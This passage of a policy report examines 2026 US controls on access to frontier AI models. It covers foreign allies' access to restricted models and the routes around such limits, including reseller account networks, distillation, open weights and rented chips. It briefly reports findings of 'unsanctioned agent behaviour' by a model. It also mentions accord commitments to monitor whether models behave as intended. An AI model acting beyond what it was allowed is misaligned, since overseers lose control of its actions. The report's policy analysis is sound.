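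This happened five weeks before the agencies finished their framework, when the government may not yet have had a threshold for classing GPT-5.6 as a covered model. De Mooy puts the limited release at two weeks and notes that nobody had defined when that period began, what would justify extending it or what would happen when it ended.

OpenAI had its own reasons to go slowly. It called GPT-5.6 Sol its most capable model yet for cybersecurity, and said that uncertainty about how people might use it was one reason for a phased release. But it also wrote that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", and described its consent as the quickest way to a broad release. Even without an explicit threat, OpenAI had reason to consent. A refusal might have brought a letter like the one Anthropic received, which had already kept two models offline for two weeks,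 while consent delayed the broad release by about as long but let OpenAI serve some customers in the meantime.

The review is therefore legally voluntary, and probably voluntary in practice for a developer whose models are well behind the best. For OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, refusing carries a risk that few boards would accept. An informal request is also harder to challenge than a letter. Legion could sue over the June order, but a company left out of the GPT-5.6 preview had no license requirement to challenge, only OpenAI's decision about whom to serve.

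### The companies' accord and a power to block

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named for the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company agreed to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

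Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government chooses neither the auditors nor a common method of testing. The auditors report to a committee of the company's board. That is more outside scrutiny than some of these companies had before, but it gives officials no say over a release. The accord also deals largely with a different danger from the one in June. Companies are asked to make sure that their models don't break into systems in unintended ways, whereas Commerce feared that foreign spies would use Fable to break into them deliberately.

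The companies have since accepted some deadlines. CNA (2026) reported that, after a meeting on December 3, the White House said the companies would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for controlling their models by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. It is too early to know whether anyone will publish the results.

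The signers also agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Congress has several proposals. De Mooy describes a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require Commerce to notify congressional leaders and committees of serious incidents. The Congressional Research Service lists a third that would require an evaluation of certain models before deployment. As these two sources describe them, the proposals provide for testing and disclosure, but it is unclear who could stop a release.

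On the night it lost Fable, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments" through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". With such a statute, Commerce would not have to treat a chatbot's answers as exports, and the law could apply to a dangerous model regardless of who uses it.

One objection is that such a statute would create the licensing system that Trump disclaimed in June. Large companies could pay for lawyers and wait for approval far more easily than a start-up could, so Anthropic's support for it is partly self-interested. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, already sees a "de facto licensing regime" in the secret framework, Semafor reported. His criticism applies to a statute too, but it also supports having one, because companies can read a statute and challenge officials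 who go beyond it.

De Mooy's suggestions for the voluntary review would work equally well in a law. The review would have a time limit, and the developer could release the model when it expired unless officials invoked a specific legal power and gave their reasons. Every decision would come with a written explanation and a right of appeal to another authority. Release by default is contentious because a dangerous model could be released if the reviewers were slow. But without it, an agency that is unsure can always ask for another week, and nobody will blame it for the delay.

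Congress could also wait for the courts to rule. MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute* summarizes a July report by Congress's research service that includes this among several options. Waiting might settle Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but probably not the limits of export control, because ECRA keeps most such claims out of court.

### Foreign users under each instrument

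Lutnick's letter was the only measure the government used in 2026 that expressly treated foreign users differently from Americans, but in practice both lost access. Trump's executive order contains no rule about users' nationality, so foreign and American users both wait while a model is under review.

American and foreign organizations may not wait equally long for access. Early access is meant to protect critical infrastructure, and the operators Trump mentioned were rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. An American power company therefore has a plausible claim to become a trusted partner, while a French one doesn't know whether it can apply. OpenAI complained that the GPT-5.6 preview kept its best tools from "global partners", among others, but it never named the 20 organizations in the preview, so outsiders can't tell whether any were foreign.

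Conner says the secret framework may bar developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That would matter to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tested Fable before its launch. Developers outside the United States would have to submit their models to an American spy agency, and Ropes & Gray expects this to raise security concerns in their home countries.

A published rule could restrict only some users, for example by requiring a license for China but not for France. Anthropic or OpenAI would then need to know where its users really are. The House's Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce treat foreign persons differently from Americans, whereas the kind of law on unsafe deployments that Anthropic wants could apply to everyone. A rule that applies to everyone removes the need to check nationality, and it makes sense if officials fear that criminals anywhere will misuse a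 model. If they are worried only about Chinese military intelligence, such a rule also delays access for several hundred million other people.

| Instrument | Speed | Whom it binds | What a company can predict | Who can hold officials to account | Foreign and American users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private letter | Hours | The company that receives it | Very little | Congress, afterwards; courts hardly at all | The June letter named foreign persons, but Americans lost access too |
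| Published rule | The same day if urgent, often months | Every developer and exporter it covers | A good deal, if the threshold is clear | Congress and public critics; courts hardly at all | Can differ by country |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days' government access; no limit on the other stages | Nobody in law | Little while the framework is secret | Congress, if it gets the documents | No stated difference, but American infrastructure may come first |
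| Informal request, as for GPT-5.6 | As fast as the company agrees | Nobody in law | Almost nothing | Hardly anyone | No stated difference; nearly everyone waited |
| White House accord | First deadlines on December 31, 2026 | Six signers, morally | Its own commitments | Not applicable: boards and auditors check the companies | No stated difference |
| Statute with power to block (proposed) | Slow to pass, then as fast as its deadlines | Every developer it covers | A good deal, if Congress sets criteria | Courts, if Congress allows appeals | Could treat everyone alike |

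## Deciding which foreign users and governments get access

In 2026 the Commerce Department, the White House and Anthropic each decided which foreigners could still use restricted AI models, and they seldom explained their decisions.

### The exemptions of June 26

Two weeks after barring every foreign person from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Lutnick lifted the Mythos restriction for the organizations on a list attached to his letter, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff. The list included more than 100 American institutions, among them major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Earlier in the month, 200 organizations had access to Mythos, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

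Lutnick trusted the listed organizations to supervise their staff, so citizenship mattered only outside them. From June 26, an Indian engineer at a listed power company in Ohio could use a model that Anthropic considers too dangerous for general release. A Canadian doing the same job at a utility in Ontario could not, even if Anthropic had approved the utility at the start of the month.

The exemption makes it harder to defend an original order that was so broad. If a foreign engineer can safely be given access because her employer supervises her, the danger comes mostly from unsupervised access, and a well-run hospital in Lyon supervises its staff too. The government could answer that it can inspect and prosecute an American employer far more easily than a foreign one.

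Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", Axios reported. He didn't explain how an organization could join it, and Semafor found that foreign governments and companies didn't know when they would get access. American officials had worried that Anthropic was sharing Mythos with partners too closely linked to China. Their concern was reportedly about a South Korean telecommunications provider. This may be why they left all foreign organizations off the list, though excluding the provider would have dealt with that case.

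### Who kept Mythos restricted after June 30

When Lutnick withdrew the license requirement on June 30, Fable 5 returned to users worldwide, but Mythos 5 did not, because Anthropic had never offered it to the public. The company had begun in April by giving access to around 40 organizations, only 12 of which it named, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). British intelligence had access through the UK's AI Security Institute.

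On June 2, Anthropic offered 150 more organizations in 15 countries access to its Mythos model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* reports that the Financial Times named 14 countries with members in the program: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, India, Switzerland and seven EU members, including France and Germany. The new organizations cover power grids, water systems, hospitals and phone networks, which the first group did not, according to Newswav's *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model*.

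Company policy explains why the public couldn't use Mythos, but not why these foreign partners didn't regain access in July, when Anthropic no longer needed a license to serve them. Anthropic had promised to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, however, and Lutnick could reimpose the license requirement. In August Anthropic wrote that it was expanding access "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government" (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The decision was legally Anthropic's, but it had strong reasons to ask officials first. Like the companies left out of the GPT-5.6 preview, a foreign organization that Anthropic turned away had no government decision to challenge.

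The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* describes Gold Eagle, a White House scheme, as something close to a gating mechanism. Anthropic lists it among efforts to coordinate fixes for software flaws. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the people coordinating fixes may also want to choose which defenders get the model first.

Foreigners had less access to the newest Mythos model in September than Anthropic had offered them in early June, even though no export control was in force. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Mint reported that the company said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations".

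### The EU's wait for Mythos 5

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited more than three months for access to Anthropic's Mythos. After lobbying from the EU, Anthropic proposed in late May to give the agency access, and the two sides argued over its type and scope, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The June order interrupted the talks. In early July, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the EU was looking forward to "intensifying" them and had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime (Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026, a repost of an Axios article). On September 10, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it.

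The June order was in force for less than three of those roughly 15 weeks. Anthropic declined to comment, so outsiders can't tell how much of the remaining delay came from its terms, from ENISA's demands or from Washington.

ENISA received Mythos 5 about 13 weeks after its launch. It did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier, 12 weeks after Mythos 5. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, in November. At that pace, an agency that waits 13 weeks for each version will always be at least one version behind.

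### Britain's place in the queue

Britain's AI Security Institute wanted Mythos 5.1 so it could test the model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, which it usually does before a model's release. Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model the institute did not get to test in advance, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. ITPro cites a Financial Times report that similar American organizations did get access, and that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among US companies.

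According to Mint, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The reported request did not name Google. A senior official said the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners got them, because the companies are American and the administration has treated every new frontier model this way.

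A rule that Americans test first doesn't necessarily shut Britain out. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, as its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee. But such a rule doesn't fully explain why the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had presumably let the US government test the model before launching it on September 1, yet the institute still had no access on September 10. Anthropic said that only US organizations could have the model, which would exclude the institute entirely rather than make it wait for Americans to finish testing.

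Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that excluding allied safety institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation that governments would need in a shared crisis. The British institute had recently published findings on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, a kind of problem American officials also need to know about. Its access is also unusually easy to supervise, because a limited number of testers use the model on Anthropic's servers. But British intelligence got the first Mythos through the institute, so an American official could reasonably regard access for its testers as access for a foreign spy agency, even a friendly one.

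### Applying for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic now takes applications for Mythos. Its three-tier Cyber Verification Program gives security professionals models with fewer safeguards, and in October Anthropic opened the program to users of Mythos 5.1 and later versions.

| Tier | Intended for | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, individual researchers | No default limit | Two days |
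| Red Team Access | Teams that attack systems, with permission, to test them | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Up to 25 | None |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) does not list eligible countries. A hospital group in Lyon can apply, and so can an independent researcher there who has a paid account and a passport. Anthropic considers an applicant's work, whether it can verify the applicant's identity, and the legal environment, including the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or that a government could compel access. It is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, so an allied country's defense contractor might be less likely to get access than a hospital.

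The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. Anthropic moved existing members of Project Glasswing into this tier without requiring new approval for current models, so a foreign organization that was already a member has an advantage over a new applicant. The company says it is working with the government to make more organizations eligible "both in the US and internationally", which suggests that some foreign applicants still don't qualify. Its published rules don't include the number of foreign applicants approved.

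Individual applicants must show a government photo ID, and organizations must supply their legal name, address and registration number. These checks would make another order like the one in June easier to carry out for Mythos, because Anthropic could quickly identify the foreign organizations. It would still not know the nationality of every employee whom an American customer had added to its account. Lutnick exempted those employees on June 26, so a new order that began with the same exemption might be workable on the first day.

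The Commission had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in July, and Britain had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its autumn release. On the limited evidence of these individual cases, OpenAI gave foreign governments steadier access in the summer than Anthropic did.

### What a delay costs defenders

A defender who receives a model like Mythos has to scan their own software, check which reported flaws are real, write and test repairs, and install them on every machine. The repairs protect no one until they are installed, and an attacker with a similar model needs only one flaw that is still open. Anthropic restricted Mythos to give defenders a head start, and those who get the model late lose some or all of that head start.

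Suppose attackers will have an equally good model 26 weeks after a frontier model launches, and a hospital group needs 20 weeks to find and repair the flaws in its systems.

- With access on the first day, it finishes in week 20, six weeks before the attackers are ready.
- With a delay of 18 days, the length of the June order, it finishes in week 23 and still has about three weeks to spare.
- With a delay of 13 weeks, like ENISA's, it finishes in week 33, after seven weeks in which attackers could have used any flaw still open.

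Delaying defenders' access to a model is fairly harmless if they can still finish repairs before attackers catch up. Each week of delay beyond that point adds a week of exposure. Officials who set a waiting period need to estimate how soon attackers will catch up and how long repairs will take, and both are hard to know.

American defenders can protect foreigners too, because when a large software company fixes its product, customers in every country can install the update. But attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed, so customers who are slow to update may be in more danger than before. Nobody in the United States will repair software that foreign organizations write for themselves, such as a program a French water company wrote for its own pumps.

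The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have warned that AI keeps shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. They urged organizations to use AI for defense and said assumptions about cyber risk could be outdated in "months, not years", according to Information Age's *Call to action*. At about the same time, the US government barred users in the other four countries from the two models.

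*Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the security specialists who signed the open letter against the June order called Mythos "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They also wrote that Chinese models were only months behind. If so, foreign defenders lose less by waiting for Mythos, because they can use other models. But attackers can use those models too, so the restriction also protects less. Officials can't consistently claim both that Mythos is uniquely dangerous and that allies can easily do without it.

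### Criteria for choosing recipients

Lutnick first decided access by nationality, which fits export law and requires no judgment about individual applicants. Nationality also has some security value, since a hostile government can threaten its citizens' relatives at home. But within two weeks he dropped this test for the staff of organizations he trusted, and it is a crude test for everyone else because it favors a careless American contractor over a Canadian official with a security clearance.

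Favoring allies makes more sense. Allied governments already protect American secrets and prosecute people who steal them, and an intruder in an ally's network may find a way into an American one. But an alliance with a country doesn't make every company there trustworthy. The partner that worried officials was reportedly a company in South Korea, an American ally. Governments outside the closest alliances also want to be considered. Omran Sharaf, a senior official in the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry, told Axios that "trusted partners and strategic partners" should take part, so that countries apply similar standards instead of having them imposed. The G7 countries discussed a trusted-partner scheme in June. Chatham House expects that limiting a scheme to certain countries would deepen fears of a gap between those with access and those without.

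A recipient's security most directly affects the risk that a model will reach the wrong people. For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires background checks, devices the organization controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. An applicant in any country can meet such conditions, and the provider can withdraw access from one that doesn't. But Anthropic relies heavily on what applicants attest about themselves, and large organizations will meet the requirements much more easily than small ones.

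Judging by defensive need would favor organizations whose failure would hurt the most people. Anthropic used this test when it expanded Glasswing in June, estimating that a successful attack on most of the members could affect more than 100 million people. But the organizations with the greatest need are often badly defended, so they are the most likely to let a thief into their account. Indirect access can partly solve this. Since August, business customers of Anthropic's code-checking service have been able to scan their software with Mythos. They get a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they can't tell the model to write an attack.

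The last possible criterion is reciprocity, or asking for something in return. It works well for security requests, such as asking recipients to report the flaws they find to the software's makers, or asking a foreign testing institute to share its results. It works less well as a trade bargain. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI, in the same weeks that Washington was restricting their access to models. Regnier ruled out concessions on European law, saying that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". If access to a security tool depends on unrelated concessions, a government has to worry that it could lose the tool in the next trade dispute.

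Need and security would be the best basis for deciding access. Need could determine who goes first, and security could determine whether an applicant uses the model directly or gets only scans. Allies' applications could then be processed quickly, but would still go through the checks.

### Americans first or the Five Eyes first

An administration official defended serving Americans first on the day of the June order, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which could happen within a few weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Each new user adds some risk of a leak, and a leak is most harmful while American systems are still open to attack. The US government also answers to American voters for American hospitals and power grids. Since many of the companies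 that make the world's software are American, serving them first also helps people elsewhere.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who has worked with Republican Jay Obernolte on AI legislation, wants Australia and the other Five Eyes countries to have priority access. She told an Australian newspaper that the administration was wrong to withhold Mythos from partners whose intelligence the United States relies on, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. She also wants a unified "Western stack" of software. David Wroe of Good Ancestors, an Australian organization, welcomed her comments but understood why American companies and officials are careful about who gets powerful tools.

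Trahan's argument is strongest for government agencies. The five countries share intelligence, so a flaw in an Australian network may expose American secrets, and fixing it is partly in America's interest. The allied agencies also have long experience guarding each other's secrets, which reduces the risk that worried Lutnick. If the official's estimate of a "few weeks" was accurate, the reason for making the agencies wait largely no longer applied by September, when Britain could not get Mythos 5.1.

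Her proposal is weaker as a rule for everyone else. The Five Eyes grew out of cooperation on intercepting communications, and membership has little to do with who runs vulnerable infrastructure or important software. Her rule would put a small firm in New Zealand ahead of a German power grid or a Japanese hospital network. The June expansion included organizations in seven EU countries, Japan and South Korea, and a Five Eyes rule would give all of them lower priority.

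The United States can take a short head start and still give allies early access if the head start has an end date. The government could reserve a new model for its own systems for the first few weeks, then open it to allied agencies and testing institutes, and let other foreign organizations apply on the same terms as American ones. Officials who wanted more time would have to justify it. Without an end date, each new version restarts the wait, and because versions arrive every ten to twelve weeks, the temporary preference for Americans becomes permanent.

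## Closing the ways around a restriction

A foreign organization that American officials have barred from a model may be able to buy access to it through a company in another country, train its own model on that model's answers, download a rival that is nearly as good, or rent chips and build a model itself. American companies and officials have tried to close all of these routes, and some are much easier to close than others.

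### Subsidiaries and resellers

In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they supply advanced AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of the Chinese technology companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parents are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* that the sales were still legal. The list mainly limits what the Pentagon itself may buy, and Singapore isn't a restricted destination. Alibaba is challenging its listing in court as "arbitrary and capricious", according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*.

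US chip controls already take the buyer's ownership into account. Since October 2023, an exporter has needed a license to supply the most advanced AI chips to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is. Nvidia therefore needs a license to sell its best chips to Alibaba's Singapore unit, but OpenAI can sell the unit access to models that run on thousands of those chips. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the disclosure revived an American debate about putting chip-style restrictions on models. Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, complained that the White House talks about beating China at AI while neglecting export controls, which he considers the most effective way to do it.

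A ban's wording determines which subsidiaries it covers. Lutnick's June letter covered every foreign person, so it would have cut off Alibaba's Singapore unit but not a subsidiary incorporated in Delaware. A ban only on users in China would have covered neither. A ban based on the location of the parent's headquarters would cover both, provided someone traces the ownership.

Anthropic applies an ownership test although no law requires it to. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organizations controlled from places it doesn't serve, such as China, "regardless of where they operate". The ban includes any organization more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. This rule is harder to apply to a chain of part-owned companies than to a wholly owned subsidiary. Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns 60% of a holding company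 in Singapore, which owns 60% of a firm in Thailand. Multiplying the stakes gives the Shenzhen company 36% of the Thai firm, which is below the 50% threshold, but it can still control the firm through the holding company. Anthropic's broader wording about control would probably still exclude the firm, but Anthropic's staff would have to discover the arrangement first.

OpenAI blocks direct access from mainland China but serves certain Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its safeguards and monitor for misuse. It told the Financial Times, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access". Google said that its services are available in Hong Kong and Singapore and that its policies forbid distillation.

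Anthropic justifies its rule by arguing that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever its employees would prefer, and that a subsidiary abroad faces the same pressure. OpenAI's approach has the advantage that the customer buys under its own name. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended users linked to Alibaba after detecting possible distillation, which it could do partly because it knew who they were. But by then it had already answered their questions. Monitoring after the sale may be enough for a general-purpose model, where the harm builds up slowly. A check on ownership before the sale makes more sense for a model like Mythos, because a few answers could be enough to break into a network.

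An ownership rule affects only companies that disclose their identity. Others can buy access from unofficial resellers, who open accounts in bulk and sell to customers the provider would refuse. In February 2026 Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed Chinese AI laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers to make them harder to notice. When Anthropic closed accounts, the resellers opened new ones. Anthropic can ask Amazon and Google, which resell Claude under contract, to check their customers. It has no such contract with illicit resellers, whose customers never appear in its records under their own names.

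### Distillation

To distill a stronger model, a laboratory writes a large set of questions, collects the model's answers and trains its own model to answer similarly. The laboratory never touches the stronger model's weights, so guarding them doesn't prevent distillation. Distillation saves money because the stronger model's developer has already paid to find out what a good answer looks like. It works better when the answers include the reasoning steps, which is one reason American companies often show users only a summary of those steps.

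In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), of exchanging more than 16 million questions and answers with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said technical details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff. Free Press Journal reports a separate claim by Anthropic about Alibaba, involving 28 million exchanges.

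Account records are fairly good evidence that someone collected answers on a large scale. But only Anthropic can see them, and it has a commercial interest in suggesting that its Chinese rivals owe their progress to copying. The records also don't show how much the rivals' models improved. A rough calculation gives some idea of what 28 million exchanges could and couldn't do, assuming the average answer is 1,000 tokens long and costs $25 per million tokens.

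- Text collected: 28 million × 1,000 = 28 billion tokens.
- Share of a full training set: Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, so 28 billion is about 0.2% of that.
- Cost: 28,000 million-token units × $25 = $700,000.

No laboratory could build a strong model from 28 billion tokens alone, so it would have to get most of the model's general knowledge elsewhere. But developers add many of the most valuable skills, such as writing code and using other software, in a later stage of training that needs much less text. For that stage, 28 billion well-chosen tokens is a lot, and $700,000 is very little to pay for them. Distillation therefore probably helps a capable laboratory catch up faster, but it doesn't make a weak laboratory strong.

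Limits on each account do little to stop this. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A provider has to look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of new customers asking the same kinds of question. It can also give shorter answers or hide more of the reasoning, but that makes the product worse for honest customers too.

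The government has even fewer good options against distillation. The accounts used for it already violated Anthropic's terms, and a license requirement would put the legal risk mainly on Anthropic, the company being deceived. Officials could instead put the laboratory responsible on the Entity List, as Commerce did with the Chinese AI company Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military. That sanction matters less to a laboratory that already trains on Chinese chips, and officials would have to prove copying with records they can't easily publish.

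### Open weights

A barred user can download an open-weight model directly, without an account, a subsidiary or a reseller. Once the developer has posted the weights for anyone to download, the EAR's exclusion for published technology and software applies to them. The exclusion protects ordinary scientific publishing. It also avoids the need to license public downloads, which would be impractical because a license is permission to send an item to a particular recipient and a public download has none.

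The Biden administration could have tried to narrow this exclusion in its rule on model weights, but it did not restrict open models. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open model, because BIS reasoned that controlling them would achieve nothing. A future administration could require American developers to get a license before publishing weights, but it would then face the free-speech arguments from the encryption cases in their strongest form.

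Such a requirement would not affect Moonshot, which publishes its weights from China. Officials could restrict the use of Chinese models inside the United States, but a user in Paris or Tehran could still download them. American companies also say they don't want such a restriction. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, questioned whether they meant it. Some of them sell chips or cloud services to people who run open models, so they have a business reason to want Chinese models available.

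Barred users who download an open model lose only the difference in capability between it and the best closed one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. He used scores from Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently and combines several benchmarks into an index. The lag is roughly the time since a closed model first matched the open model's current score.

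This method has some weaknesses. Developers can tune a model to do well on known benchmarks, so an open model may be further behind in ordinary work than its scores suggest. An average over many subjects can also hide a large gap in the subject that worries officials. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a gap in hacking ability about twice as large as Raschka's figure. Both figures also leave out models that the companies haven't released at all.

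A new Mythos version comes out every ten to twelve weeks, so a lag of three months is about one version, and a lag of six to seven months is two or three. A translator in Lyon would hardly notice being one version behind, but being two or three behind could decide whether an attack on a well-defended network succeeds, because the defenders may already have used the newer model to find and repair the flaws. A ban on hosted access therefore keeps more of its value in hacking, the field that prompted the June order, than in general use.

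Running a large open model requires hardware that a hospital or a ministry can afford but individuals usually can't. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), compressed to half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least seven of them, and in practice a server with eight. Individuals can still use the model through any company, in any country, that has downloaded it and offers it online.

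### Rented chips

A user barred from a model can instead rent chips to run open weights or train their own model. For a few years, renting was the easiest way for Chinese companies to use advanced American chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of those chips after BIS restricted direct sales to China, and their data centers rented them out, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Digital Watch's *AI development by Chinese companies shifts abroad* relayed a 2025 report, which Reuters could not verify, that Chinese technology firms were training their newest models on leased servers outside China.

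BIS tried to close this route with an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, when it also removed the old control on model weights. BIS enforces the rule, but its press release said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed BIS to issue it (BIS, 2026).

The central provision is section 744.24 of the EAR. It requires a license to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to a foreign data center if the supplier knows that the center provides or will provide more than a certain amount of computing power to restricted companies. The requirement applies in every foreign country, including allied ones.

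A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China (including Hong Kong), Russia or Iran. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, while National Law Review gives the number as 22. The rules on hosted models have no headquarters test, so Alibaba's Singapore unit counts as restricted when it rents chips but not when it uses ChatGPT.

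Law firms disagree about whether the rule covers companies with Chinese owners but headquarters elsewhere. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes companies owned or controlled by people or entities in the listed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives only the headquarters test. The difference seems to come from a note to the rule that requires suppliers to find out whether a data center has checked its customers for direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be stretching "ultimate parent" to include control. BIS wrote in its preamble that it wanted to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings or spinoffs, so a data center operator would be wise to assume the broader reading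 until BIS clarifies it.

BIS measures the computing power in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of almost 16,000. The "aggregate" TPP is the sum of the chips' TPPs, and the threshold is 12 million.

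- At 16,000 per H100: 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.
- At the exact figure of 15,832: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96, so the 758th chip crosses the line.
- With Nvidia's newer B200, at 36,000 each: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.3, so the 334th chip crosses it.

The abandoned Biden rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice as much. A large modern data center holds tens of thousands of chips, so 750 chips are a small part of what it holds.

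The threshold is low enough to stop a company from training a frontier model in one place. At 40% of peak speed, a fairly typical figure for a long training run, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that the Biden rule used to define an advanced model. Smaller projects are still possible. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model in 2024, on chips with the same TPP as the H100, so 750 chips would finish that run in about five months. They could also run more than 90 copies of the trillion-parameter open model described above.

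BIS adds together restricted customers' use at a single data center or across "linked" ones, which are separate sites that work together as one system. This prevents an operator from splitting a large cluster into several small ones on paper. But as WilmerHale describes the calculation, it does not combine what one customer rents from unconnected operators.

### Existing customers and indirect ones

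Many data centers already had Chinese customers when the rule took effect. An operator that was providing significant computing power to restricted companies must get a license within 90 days to continue, or "face future export restrictions". Counting from November 19, the deadline is February 17, 2027. The operator must have the license by then, not just a pending application. BIS will decide case by case.

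The 90-day provision is badly drafted. BIS didn't define "significant", although most lawyers assume it means more than 12 million TPP. WilmerHale points out that BIS also didn't identify which prohibition the license would exempt an operator from. Computing used only to recommend products or posts is exempt if the supplier reports it, but Katten notes that BIS contradicts this in the preamble, where it says that operators of such systems also need a license after 90 days. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

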